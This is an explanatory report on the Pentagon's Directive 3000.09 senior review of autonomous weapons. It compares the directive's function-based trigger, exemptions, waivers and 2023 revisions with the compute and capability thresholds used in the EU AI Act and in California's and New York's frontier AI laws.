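# The Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons as a model for capability-triggered review of frontier AI

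## Background: review gates, risk, and the two kinds of rule compared

An organization that builds many dangerous systems has to decide which ones need special review by its most senior people, because they cannot look closely at everything. It can decide by risk, estimating how likely an accident is and how bad it would be, and requiring senior review when the estimate is high. Or it can decide by function, naming something a system might be able to do and requiring senior review of every system that can do it, however safe its builders believe it to be.

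Since 2012 the US Department of Defense has based one review requirement on what a weapon does, specifically whether it chooses its own targets. Governments and AI companies now have to decide what should trigger review of the most capable AI models, and they have mostly chosen the amount of computation used to build a model or its results on tests of dangerous abilities instead. The weapons rule is about a decade older, so outsiders have had more time to find its weak points.

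An executive order in September 2025 gave the Department of Defense a second title, the Department of War, as described in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Restores the United States Department of War* (2025). In July 2026 the House of Representatives passed a defense bill that would write the new name into law, according to PBS News' *House votes to adopt Department of War renaming* (2026). "The Pentagon" here means the department under either name.

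### The parts of a review gate

A review gate is a point that a project may not pass until a named authority has approved it. Suppose, for example, that a port requires the harbormaster's approval before any ship carrying more than 500 tonnes of ammonium nitrate, a fertilizer that can explode, may enter the harbor.

The 500 tonnes is the trigger, the fact about a ship that makes the review compulsory. The port may also write an exemption into the rule, leaving a whole class of ships, such as naval vessels, outside the review.

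The gate's position determines when review happens. The port has put its gate at the harbor mouth. It could have put it at the port of loading, where a refusal would cost the shipowner much less, or at the quay, where the harbormaster could inspect the cargo properly but the ship would already be next to the town. Later review is better informed but harder to act on, which is why some rules have two gates.

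The standard of approval is what the harbormaster has to be satisfied of before saying yes. It might be a list that anyone could check, such as a maximum temperature in the hold and no fuel oil stored alongside. Stated, testable standards like these are called acceptance criteria. The standard might also be just a phrase such as "adequate precautions", in which case the outcome depends almost entirely on who decides. If the harbormaster's budget comes from docking fees, shipowners can probably expect a more lenient reading of "adequate" than a fire chief would give.

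Finally, the transport minister can grant a waiver, for example to let one loaded ship come in unreviewed during a storm. The minister signs the waiver, which covers only that ship on that night, whereas the naval exemption covers every warship for as long as the rule lasts and needs no signature.

Changing one part tends to affect the others. If the port lowers the trigger to five tonnes, the harbormaster will need far more staff or have to approve most ships after a brief look. If the port makes the standard very strict, shipowners will start loading 499 tonnes to avoid review.

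### How weapon engineers grade risk

"Risk" has a narrower meaning in engineering than in conversation. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard known as MIL-STD-882E, defines the safety terms used for US weapons. A hazard is a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap, and a mishap is an event that unintentionally kills or injures people or damages property or the environment. Risk combines severity, the size of a mishap's possible consequences, with probability, the likelihood that the mishap will happen. A hazard that could have terrible consequences can therefore still carry a modest risk if the mishap is unlikely enough.

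The standard has four grades of severity. Catastrophic covers a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage or a loss of $10 million or more. Critical covers, among other things, permanent partial disability and losses from $1 million up to $10 million. Marginal and Negligible run down from there to injuries that cost nobody a day's work. Probability has five working grades, from Frequent to Improbable, and a sixth, Eliminated, for hazards that no longer exist. Engineers should use measured rates where they have them and verbal descriptions where they do not. Improbable generally means less than one in a million. A matrix then turns each pair of grades into a risk level:

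| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

In a hypothetical example using the real grades, an artillery vehicle has a powered shell-loading arm, and the hazard is that the arm can move while the crew hatch is open. It could crush a crew member's hand, causing a permanent partial disability, so the severity is Critical. The engineers think this will probably happen at some time in the life of a vehicle, so the probability is Occasional, and the matrix rates the risk as Serious. They then fit a switch that cuts the arm's power whenever the hatch opens. The accident is now unlikely but still possible, so the probability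 falls to Remote and the risk to Medium.

Under the standard, an authorized official must accept every known risk before anyone is exposed to it. For Serious and High risks, a representative of the units that will use the equipment must formally concur first, so the drop to Medium removes that requirement. The risk level therefore works as a trigger, and the easiest way to avoid it is to lower the estimate. A lower estimate can come from honest engineering, as with the switch, or from optimism, and the program that wants the weapon does much of the grading itself.

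The matrix is coarse, and its top severity category starts at a single death, which both matter to anyone who hopes to use it elsewhere. A fatal accident with odds below one in a million gets the same Medium rating as a trivial injury that happens constantly. Ten thousand deaths are rated Catastrophic, the same as one death, unless a program gets approval for its own matrix.

The method is also hard to apply to software. Engineers can count how often a hydraulic valve fails, but according to MIL-STD-882E the failure probability of a single software function is "difficult at best" to determine, and past data cannot supply it. For software, the standard therefore replaces probability with degree of control. Engineers sort each function into one of five categories. The highest is for software that controls potentially dangerous hardware with no possibility of a planned, safe intervention before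 a mishap, and the lowest is for software with no bearing on safety. Category and severity form a second matrix, which gives an index for how much checking the software must get. At the strictest level, engineers must analyze the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. The matrix lets them set the level of checking without estimating how often the code will fail, and the standard states explicitly that it is not an assessment of risk.

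These details come from the May 2012 text. GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), a standards catalogue entry, lists an amended version from September 2023 as current.

### A trigger that ignores both numbers

A functional trigger depends on what a system is able or intended to do. Like the software rule, it leaves out probability, but it also leaves out severity. The rule for autonomous weapons in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) has a functional trigger. It applies to a weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator."

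One hypothetical drone circles over a stretch of coast, searches for enemy radar and attacks whatever radar it finds, with no operator involved after launch. Its makers have tested it for years and rate the chance of a strike on the wrong object as Improbable, so the matrix puts that risk at Medium or lower. A second drone attacks only what an operator has picked out, but it has a faulty fuze that could kill the launch crew. Its engineers expect that to happen sometime in the weapon's life, so the matrix combines a Catastrophic severity with an Occasional probability and rates the risk High. Only the first drone must go before three of the Pentagon's most senior officials. Despite its higher risk rating, the second goes through the ordinary approval process, where reviewers will presumably raise the problem with the fuze.

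The people who wrote the rule made a judgment about harm once, for a whole class of weapons, instead of leaving each program to judge its own product. As a result, the drone with the worse safety rating goes to less senior officials, which can look perverse. The radar-hunting drone's makers cannot avoid the review by showing a good test record. The record matters to the outcome, because the officials must verify, among other things, that the design minimizes the probability and consequences of failures.

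### The directive

The Pentagon issued Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 ("the directive") on November 21, 2012, when autonomous weapons were already in use. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 paper by former Pentagon AI official Gregory Allen for CSIS, a Washington research institute, notes that dozens of militaries had missile defense systems with autonomous functions. It also cites the Israeli Harpy drone, already decades old, which can loiter for up to nine hours until it detects an enemy radar and then attack it. The directive's stated purpose, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) a week after its release, was to minimize the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning force used on people or objects that nobody intended to attack. In the summer of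 2012, however, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, had urged it to use autonomy more aggressively. Michael Horowitz, the official later in charge of the policy, called the 2012 text "in many ways the world's first policy statement on autonomous weapon systems", as FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* reported. The Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023, and Horowitz told Breaking Defense (2023) and other outlets that the new version was "not a major policy change".

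The directive allows autonomous weapons, but some need senior review, the approval by top officials that the radar-hunting drone would have to get. People often mistake the directive for a ban, or for a rule that a human must approve every shot. Allen found that an Army colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements had made the second mistake in public, and that a four-star general had said much the same.

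It is also an internal policy, which the Pentagon can change. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 told the secretary of defense to issue an update within 90 days and review the policy every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Five days later the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defense bill that would write the existing review process into law, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported. Where the wording matters below, this report uses the January 2023 text.

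In February 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fell into a dispute over, among other things, the use of Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) cites the dispute as a sign that debate over the directive's definitions has spread from specialists to the public. The dispute was about using an AI model in a weapon, whereas the comparison with AI policy is about whether the model itself should have to pass a similar review.

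### Frontier AI models and their usual triggers

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of ability of its time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can draft a contract, write software and operate a computer for hours with little supervision. Developers train the model rather than programming each skill separately. They feed it enormous quantities of text and other data, and an automatic procedure adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters, to improve the model's output.

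Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each fragment of text, so a model with 200 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion fragments needs 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³, or about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A single chip doing a thousand trillion operations a second would take about 380 years. Developers use many thousands of chips at once and have to book and pay for them beforehand, so they know the approximate training compute before they start.

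Evaluations test what a model can do. Testers might check whether it can find and exploit a hidden security flaw in a program, or whether it can answer the questions an amateur would get stuck on when trying to grow a dangerous virus. Success is good evidence that the model has the ability, but failure is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because a better prompt, better tools or more time might have changed the result.

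The two usual AI triggers follow from these two measurements. A compute threshold, which several AI laws use, makes a rule apply once training compute passes a set number of FLOP. A capability threshold, which is more usual in companies' own safety frameworks, makes a rule apply once developers find, or expect, that a model has a specified dangerous ability. The AI counterpart of the weapon engineers' matrix would be a risk threshold, a limit stated as a probability and severity of harm. It has the same problem that MIL-STD-882E describes for software, but worse, because there is no long record of AI catastrophes to estimate the probability from.

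The capability threshold is more like the directive than the other kind of rule is, because the threshold and the directive both apply according to what a system can do. But a weapons program normally knows from the start of design whether its drone is supposed to pick its own targets, while an AI developer may learn what a model can do only by testing it after training.

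## How the Pentagon's senior review works, step by step

Before seeking senior officials' approval, a weapons program must determine whether the directive applies to its weapon and whether the weapon belongs to one of four exempt classes. If the weapon is covered and not exempt, it needs approval from three officials before formal development, and again from three officials before the armed forces can use it.

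### The definition that triggers review

A weapon that can select and engage its own targets meets the trigger even if a person supervises it. In the 2023 text, the Department of Defense expressly counts "operator-supervised" weapons as autonomous. The operator can stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable, but the weapon fires if the operator does nothing.

A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and guide itself to the target in the final stage, but the operator must still decide which targets to attack.

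A "specific target group" is a discrete group, such as one formation of enemy tanks or one flotilla of ships. A general class of target does not qualify, nor does a type, "such as a particular model of tank or aircraft".

Some homing missiles are hard to classify because they find their target with their own sensor after launch, and the sensor has no information about which ship the pilot chose. The directive still classifies such a missile as semi-autonomous if the crew uses tactics and procedures to maximize the chance that only the selected targets are in the sensor's view when it switches on. The category therefore depends on how people use these missiles as well as on the technology inside them.

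The definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what the weapon *can* do, while the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on what people *intend* it to do. A munition that can search for targets on its own, but that the military intends to use only against targets people have chosen, seems to meet both definitions. Because the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on intention, programs have some room to choose their own category.

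### What falls outside, and what is exempt

The directive does not apply to cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides manually (by laser or wire, for example), mines, unexploded ordnance, or systems that are not weapons. It therefore does not cover a program that breaks into enemy computers on its own or an unarmed surveillance drone. The exclusion of mines is striking, because a sea mine that waits for the sound of a passing warship arguably selects and engages its target without an operator. The exclusion of systems that are not weapons seems to cover software that recommends targets to a human planner, though the directive does not mention such software.

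The directive's other requirements don't apply to anything on that list either. An exempt weapon, by contrast, skips only the senior review. Its designers must still leave "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the people who command and operate it, testers must still try it under realistic conditions, and lawyers must still review it. It then goes through the Pentagon's ordinary approval process.

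The Department of Defense exempts four classes:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, as long as they have no mode in which their users intend them to work autonomously.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft, or bases with people on them, against attacks that leave very little time or that come in overwhelming numbers. They may select only materiel, meaning equipment and not people. The weapon can be somewhere else, connected by a network to the place it defends.
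- Operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed vehicles or vessels with nobody aboard, again only against materiel.
- Autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel, for example by jamming a radar. These need no supervision.

The trigger ignores how much harm a weapon could do, but the exemptions take some account of it. A jammer that picks its own targets kills nobody directly, and a gun that fires only at incoming missiles is unlikely to hit a bystander. The exemptions also allow for speed, since a crew under attack by twenty missiles cannot approve each shot. The exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles is harder to explain in this way. It does not require the attack to be time-critical or overwhelming, so on paper a weapon guarding an empty boat is easier to exempt than one guarding a crew.

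The military service responsible for the weapon normally makes the initial decision on whether it is exempt. The Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment must ensure that the Pentagon's purchasing guidance requires programs to document any claim to an exemption, ideally before formal development and again before fielding. But the directive does not require anyone outside the service to confirm that the claim is correct.

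### A ship's gun and a loitering munition

A crewed warship might carry a rapid-fire gun for shooting down incoming missiles. The crew may have only seconds to react, so the gun's radar finds the missile and its computer decides when to fire, while a sailor watches and can stop it with a button. The gun is an autonomous weapon because it selects its own targets. It is still exempt from senior review because a person supervises it, it fires only at materiel, and it defends a crewed ship against time-critical attacks.

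If the navy moved the gun to a ship with no crew, it would still be exempt, but under the class for uncrewed vessels. The gun would need senior review if the navy wanted it to search a coastline for enemy trucks and shoot them, because it would no longer be defending the ship.

Suppose the army has a loitering munition, a small drone with a warhead that can circle for half an hour before diving onto a target. The operator sees a truck towing a rocket launcher on the drone's video and marks the truck. The munition follows the truck, determines when to strike, and steers itself into the truck without another command. This use is semi-autonomous because an operator chose the individual target, and a munition that works only this way is exempt from the senior review.

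Then the army asks for the same munition to fly to a valley, look for a particular model of tank, and attack the first one it recognizes. The operator has chosen the valley and the model, but not an individual tank. A model of tank is not a specific target group, so the munition selects the target. No exemption applies, because the munition uses lethal force and is not defending anything, so the army must take it to senior review. If the operator had sent the munition against four tanks that a scout had just seen parked in an orchard, those four would probably have counted as a discrete group, and the attack would have been semi-autonomous.

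The two versions of the munition could have the same airframe, warhead and camera, and differ only by a software update. But that update changes the status of the whole weapon, because the directive requires review of any weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes unless another exemption applies. The army could not avoid the review by promising to use the semi-autonomous mode for most missions. The generals and admirals in charge of US operations must also ensure that nobody, including commanders in the field, uses or modifies an exempt weapon in a way that falls outside the exemption without specific approval.

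### Two rounds of approval

The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, who receives the requests, takes part in both rounds, as does the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior officer in the US military. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering joins them for the review before formal development, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment joins them for the review before fielding. All three officials in a round must approve the weapon, which must also meet the Pentagon's other requirements. If any of the three refuses, the Department of Defense's flow chart leads to a box reading "Do not develop or field the system."

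For the largest programs, formal development starts at "Milestone B", the decision that lets a program begin full engineering work on the weapon. For others, it starts after the preliminary design review, when engineers have finished reducing the main technical risks. Refusing a weapon at that point would still waste fairly little money, but officials have mostly plans to judge. By the second round they have a finished weapon and test results, but the Pentagon has already spent the development money.

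Laboratory work, early prototypes and field experiments come before the first round of review. Michael Horowitz, the official then in charge of the policy, told Breaking Defense when the 2023 version came out that the directive does not cover this science and technology phase. Even the most advanced autonomous programs were still in that phase at the time, including the Navy's experimental Sea Hunter ship. Developers can learn a good deal about how their weapon picks targets before any of these officials has approved it. They still need approval to use a prototype in a war, because the directive defines fielding as making a weapon available for operational use and expressly includes prototyping efforts.

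A weapon that the Pentagon develops and fields needs both approvals. That wording suggests that a weapon bought ready-made from a foreign manufacturer would need only the second. Exports go through a separate process.

### What the officials have to verify

The officials must verify seven things in each round. The two lists overlap but are not identical, because some questions apply only to a design and others only to a finished weapon with trained personnel.

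| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of judgment over the use of force | Demonstrations have shown that the equipment, doctrine and training let them do so lawfully and with care |
| Limits on an attack | The weapon will finish within the intended time and area, or else stop or ask the operator | No separate item |
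| People and things that are not targets | The design and the plan for using the weapon account for the risks to them | No separate item |
| Failures | The design minimizes their probability and consequences | The safeguards are in place, along with monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests assess the weapon under those conditions and show that programmers can correct it quickly |
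| Operator training | No separate item | Training and doctrine are adequate, in use and periodically reviewed |
| Controls | No separate item | Trained operators can readily understand them, see the weapon's status and switch its functions on and off |
| Artificial intelligence | Plans exist to follow the Pentagon's AI principles and strategy | Use of the AI will be consistent with them |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A legal review is complete |

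Several of these items are stricter or looser than they sound. The Department of Defense, for example, defines minimizing failures as reducing the probability and consequences of unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the aims of the mission. The department adds that this does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets. The officials are therefore balancing military value against danger, and the text does not set the level of danger they should accept. It assigns the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to set minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

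Severity matters again in the testing item, because both lists tie testing to the potential consequences of an unintended engagement or of someone unauthorized interfering with the weapon. The tank-hunting munition would presumably need more demanding tests if its warhead could destroy a building.

Quick reprogramming is required on the assumption that some faults will appear only after the weapon is in use. If the munition mistook a certain farm vehicle for a tank, for example, programmers would have to be able to correct the error soon enough for the fix to matter. Before the weapon is fielded, the officials need evidence that programmers could do this.

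The AI item applies only if the weapon uses AI, and not every autonomous weapon does. It refers to five principles that the Pentagon adopted in 2020. Under them, people must remain responsible for the AI, take deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias, understand how the system works and test it for well-defined uses. They must also be able to disengage or deactivate it if it misbehaves. Checking that a program has a plan to follow these principles is easier than checking that it follows them. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes a congressional watchdog's finding that the Pentagon's AI weapons and projects do not always adhere closely to its AI guidelines. That finding covers the Pentagon's AI work generally, so it is weak evidence of whether the three officials would catch such a lapse in a weapon they reviewed.

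### The working group

The Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group prepares the reviews, because the three senior officials cannot go through test data themselves. Its members represent the three under secretaries, the Pentagon's top lawyer, its chief AI officer, its director of operational testing and four parts of the Joint Staff. They must all be government employees or serving military personnel, so an outside scientist could not be a member. Someone from the policy side chairs the group.

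The group also advises on whether a weapon needs senior review and on problems that the review might raise. The army team with the loitering munition, for example, could ask the group whether "the tanks in that valley" is a specific target group or a type of target. But the group gives this advice only when a military service or another Pentagon body asks for it. A service that feels sure its weapon is exempt has no duty to check with the group, so the services that most need correcting may not ask.

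The group has no vote. Horowitz told Breaking Defense that it helps pull together the information senior leaders need, and that those leaders are still "ultimately making the call".

### Waivers and changed weapons

In cases of urgent military need, any one of the four officials involved in the two rounds may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense, the department's second-highest civilian, to waive the review. The department's waiver clause is a single sentence that does not define urgency, limit how long a waiver lasts, or require a full review once the emergency is over. Congress has enacted a provision titled "Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09", which AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

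A modified version of an approved weapon needs a new senior review, in both rounds, if it differs so substantially that it falls outside the scope of what the officials approved. The relevant differences are in the weapon's algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets, or the enemy countermeasures its developers expect. If the officials approved the munition for hunting one model of tank in open desert, a version for use in cities (a new environment) or for hunting mobile radars (new targets) would very likely need another review. A software release that recognizes the same tank slightly better in dust probably would not, even though the algorithm has changed.

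The rule depends heavily on the word "substantially", which will often be hard to apply to modern software. A program that updates its recognition software every month might never make a single large change, yet after two years its weapon could behave quite differently. The rule does at least compare the weapon with the version that the officials approved, not with last month's, so in principle the small changes add up, but someone has to keep track of them.

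Smaller changes still require testing. After a weapon's first operational tests, testers must check that later modifications have not weakened its critical safety features. The service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more tests. It would have to rely on this monitoring if the enemy changed tactics, for example by deploying inflatable decoy tanks, because the rule on modified versions would not clearly apply to an unmodified munition.

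An existing weapon needs review if a modification makes it autonomous, unless an exemption applies. For example, an old missile given new software that picks targets does not count as approved just because it has been in service for years.

### What changed in 2023

When the Pentagon reissued the directive, Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, an official news item, put the update down to advances in technology, a reorganized department and a different security environment. The trigger and the two rounds survived almost intact. The Department of Defense's 2012 text differs from its successor mainly in these respects:

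| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Officials before formal development | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics; Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Research and Engineering; Vice Chairman |
| Officials before fielding | The same three | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment; Vice Chairman |
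| Items to verify | Five, then six | Seven, then seven |
| Exempt classes | Three | Four |
| Modified versions of approved weapons | No specific rule on repeating the senior review | New review if substantially different |
| Help in deciding whether a weapon needs review | None | Working group and flow chart |
| Waiver | Could not remove the legal review | No such exception in the clause |

The change of under secretaries mostly follows a reorganization that split one large office into two. Officials now also have to consider the risk to people and things that are not targets, and to check the AI principles in both rounds. The 2012 text required a weapon to finish its attack within the intended time. The 2023 text adds the intended area, along with a definition of a specific target group. Under the 2012 text, an army lawyer could have argued that "tanks of this model in this valley" was a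 specific group, and there was little in the text to settle the matter.

The Pentagon also loosened the rules in 2023 by adding the exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, and by extending the one for crewed platforms and staffed bases to include weapons connected by a network. It dropped a 2012 rule that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms be designed not to start picking their own targets if the radio link failed. This may matter less than it seems, since a drone intended to pick its own targets when the link fails has an autonomous mode and so would need review anyway. But the old rule was a design requirement that a weapon had to meet whatever its makers intended.

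The waiver clause looks looser too. The 2012 version named the three approving officials together as those who could request a waiver, while the 2023 version lets any one of the four officials request it. The missing exception for legal review is less serious than it appears in the table, because the waiver covers only the senior review and the list of things the officials verify. Another part of the 2023 text still requires the services to legally review every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

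The 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon referred to intervention by a "human operator", while the 2023 definition says only "operator". This small edit attracts more suspicion than it deserves, since both glossaries define an operator as a person. The effect of a change to the definition of "target selection" is less clear. In 2012 the term meant the determination that a target is to be engaged, and in 2023 it became the identification of a target for engagement. The older wording refers to the decision to attack and the newer wording to an earlier step, so more weapons could trigger the review if the new definition were read strictly.

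### The update ordered in June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a deadline of September 3, 2026, for the next revision, with yearly reviews after that to keep up with "the rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems". No updated text had come to light by early December, so the January 2023 version is the latest one known, though the Pentagon may have issued a newer one.

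The memorandum gives few clues about what should change, and it does not mention the senior review, the exemptions or the waiver. The update must ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and it must fit the memorandum's general policy. That policy requires agencies to eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but also to ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It could support an argument that the senior review is a needless delay or an argument for more testing. The first is probably more likely to prevail, because the memorandum's opening criticizes "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations.

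Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) drew the same conclusion in a letter to Secretary Pete Hegseth a week later. Gallego warned that a rushed update could weaken the reviews and lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and asked whether anyone had had time to analyze the risks properly. He also warned that US forces depend on allies for bases and permission to fly over their territory, and could lose both after an accident with an autonomous weapon. An enemy might therefore try to cause such an accident by tricking a hastily fielded weapon into hitting the wrong target.

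Outsiders could more easily judge whether the review is a barrier if they knew how it has worked so far, but DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the Pentagon as "largely unforthcoming" about how it has applied the directive and to which weapons.

Congress may limit any update to the directive. If the Senate committee's draft defense bill became law, a later secretary could no longer remove the senior review just by signing a new directive. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would also add testing criteria and create a central record of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to make sure that the weapons work as expected against an enemy who adapts. The Pentagon's budget request for the year proposed cutting that office's funding by two-thirds.

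## Compute thresholds and other measures of scale

AI developers may have to test a finished model to learn what it can do, but they decide before training how large it will be and how much text to use. Most laws on frontier AI therefore use the size of the training run as their trigger.

### Counting the operations

Engineers usually write the rule of thumb for training compute as a formula:

C = 6 × N × D

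C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the fragments of text (often a short word or part of a longer one) that the model trains on. Predicting one token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more, for a total of about six operations per parameter for each token.

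Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released later that year, is a sparse model, meaning that only a small part of it works on any one token. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them at a time, so N is 37 billion. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

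6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Someone who put the full 671 billion into the formula would get about 6 × 10²⁵, eighteen times too much.

The European Union sets its legal threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, and California and New York set theirs at 10²⁶. Llama 3.1 405B is above the European threshold but below the state threshold. DeepSeek-V3 is below both, by factors of about 3 and 30, even though it matched or beat Llama 3.1 405B on most of the tests DeepSeek published.

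The formula covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an automatic procedure strengthens the behavior that scores well. Writing an attempt takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and training on it takes six more. Having a model like DeepSeek-V3 write 10 trillion tokens of attempts and then training it on all of them would add about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly doubling the total.

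A law therefore has to specify which operations count. California's law includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original training run. The recitals of the EU's AI Act also include computation used to generate synthetic training data, so the same model can have a higher count under the EU's Act than under California's law.

### What crossing the line sets off

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and it classifies such a model as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing this threshold, or of learning that it will. In the notification, the developer can argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument. If the model stays in the class,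 the developer must test it (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria include the model's size, its training data, its test results, the kinds of input and output it handles and how many people use it, so DeepSeek-V3's low training compute would not by itself exempt it. A developer that disagrees must wait six months after the designation to ask for a reassessment. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* identifies this power, along with the lower threshold, as a main difference between the European approach and the American bills.

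California's SB 53 has two tiers. According to the National Law Review, a "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Each must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model of that size. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the California Assembly's analysis of the bill describes as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. According to the analysis, the bill sets no particular standard for these documents. Developers must explain whether and how they manage such risks, and according to the California Legislature's digest of the bill, the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty from those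 who do not comply.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it to resemble California's law. The version they first passed applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. The amended version uses the developer's revenue instead. Large developers will have to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours.

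| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Revenue test | None | Over $500 million, for the heavier duties | Over $500 million |
| How a smaller model can come under the rules | The Commission designates it | Legislators change the definition | Legislators change the definition |
| Position in December 2026 | In force; the Commission has been able to impose fines since August | In force since January | Duties begin in January 2027 |

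Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California may go beyond disclosure, because the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps toward mandatory safety standards. Currently, none of the three laws in the table has a review requirement like the directive's. Crossing the threshold creates duties to test, publish and report, but a developer doesn't need an official's approval to release the model.

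### Why lawmakers chose compute

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue for this trigger in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, so compute gives some indication of the danger. It is also a single number that the developer knows before training starts, and an inspector can check it against records of which chips ran and for how long, without having to understand the model. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations also excludes nearly everyone, and no university laboratory would reach it by accident. On chips that each do a thousand trillion operations a second, that much computation takes about 28 million chip-hours, which would cost $56 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour.

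Compute is also hard to argue about. A developer and a regulator could disagree for months over whether a model gives an amateur real help with growing a virus, but they would probably agree quickly that a training run of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations exceeds a threshold of 10²⁵.

California's legislators evidently wanted the same qualities. They told the California Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, and the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists what it must consider. Developers should be able to tell as early as possible whether the law covers them, the test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify the answer. Few alternatives to compute would do as well on all three criteria. The department's first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions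 Code*.

Heim and Koessler recommend compute as a first filter to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. They do not claim that it measures risk, and they think other evidence should determine what the developer of such a model has to do. On their view, a harmless model that crosses the threshold is only a small problem, because someone reviews it and clears it.

### When better methods replace bigger runs

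Sara Hooker argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain, and is changing too fast, to support a fixed number. Better data, better training methods and more computation when the model is used all improve a model without a larger training run. In one of her examples, Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, a much larger model released a year earlier, in 2023. By the formula, training Falcon took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP (180 billion parameters and 3.5 trillion tokens), while training Llama took about 7 × 10²³ (8 billion and 15 trillion), less than a fifth as much.

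The directive's trigger doesn't have this weakness, since a software update alone was enough to send the army's loitering munition to senior review. If the directive had applied to drones above a certain weight, the update would not have triggered a review. Compute is a much better guide to a model's capabilities than weight is to a drone's, but a compute threshold can also miss improvements. A developer who discovers a better way to train gets a more capable model for the same number of operations.

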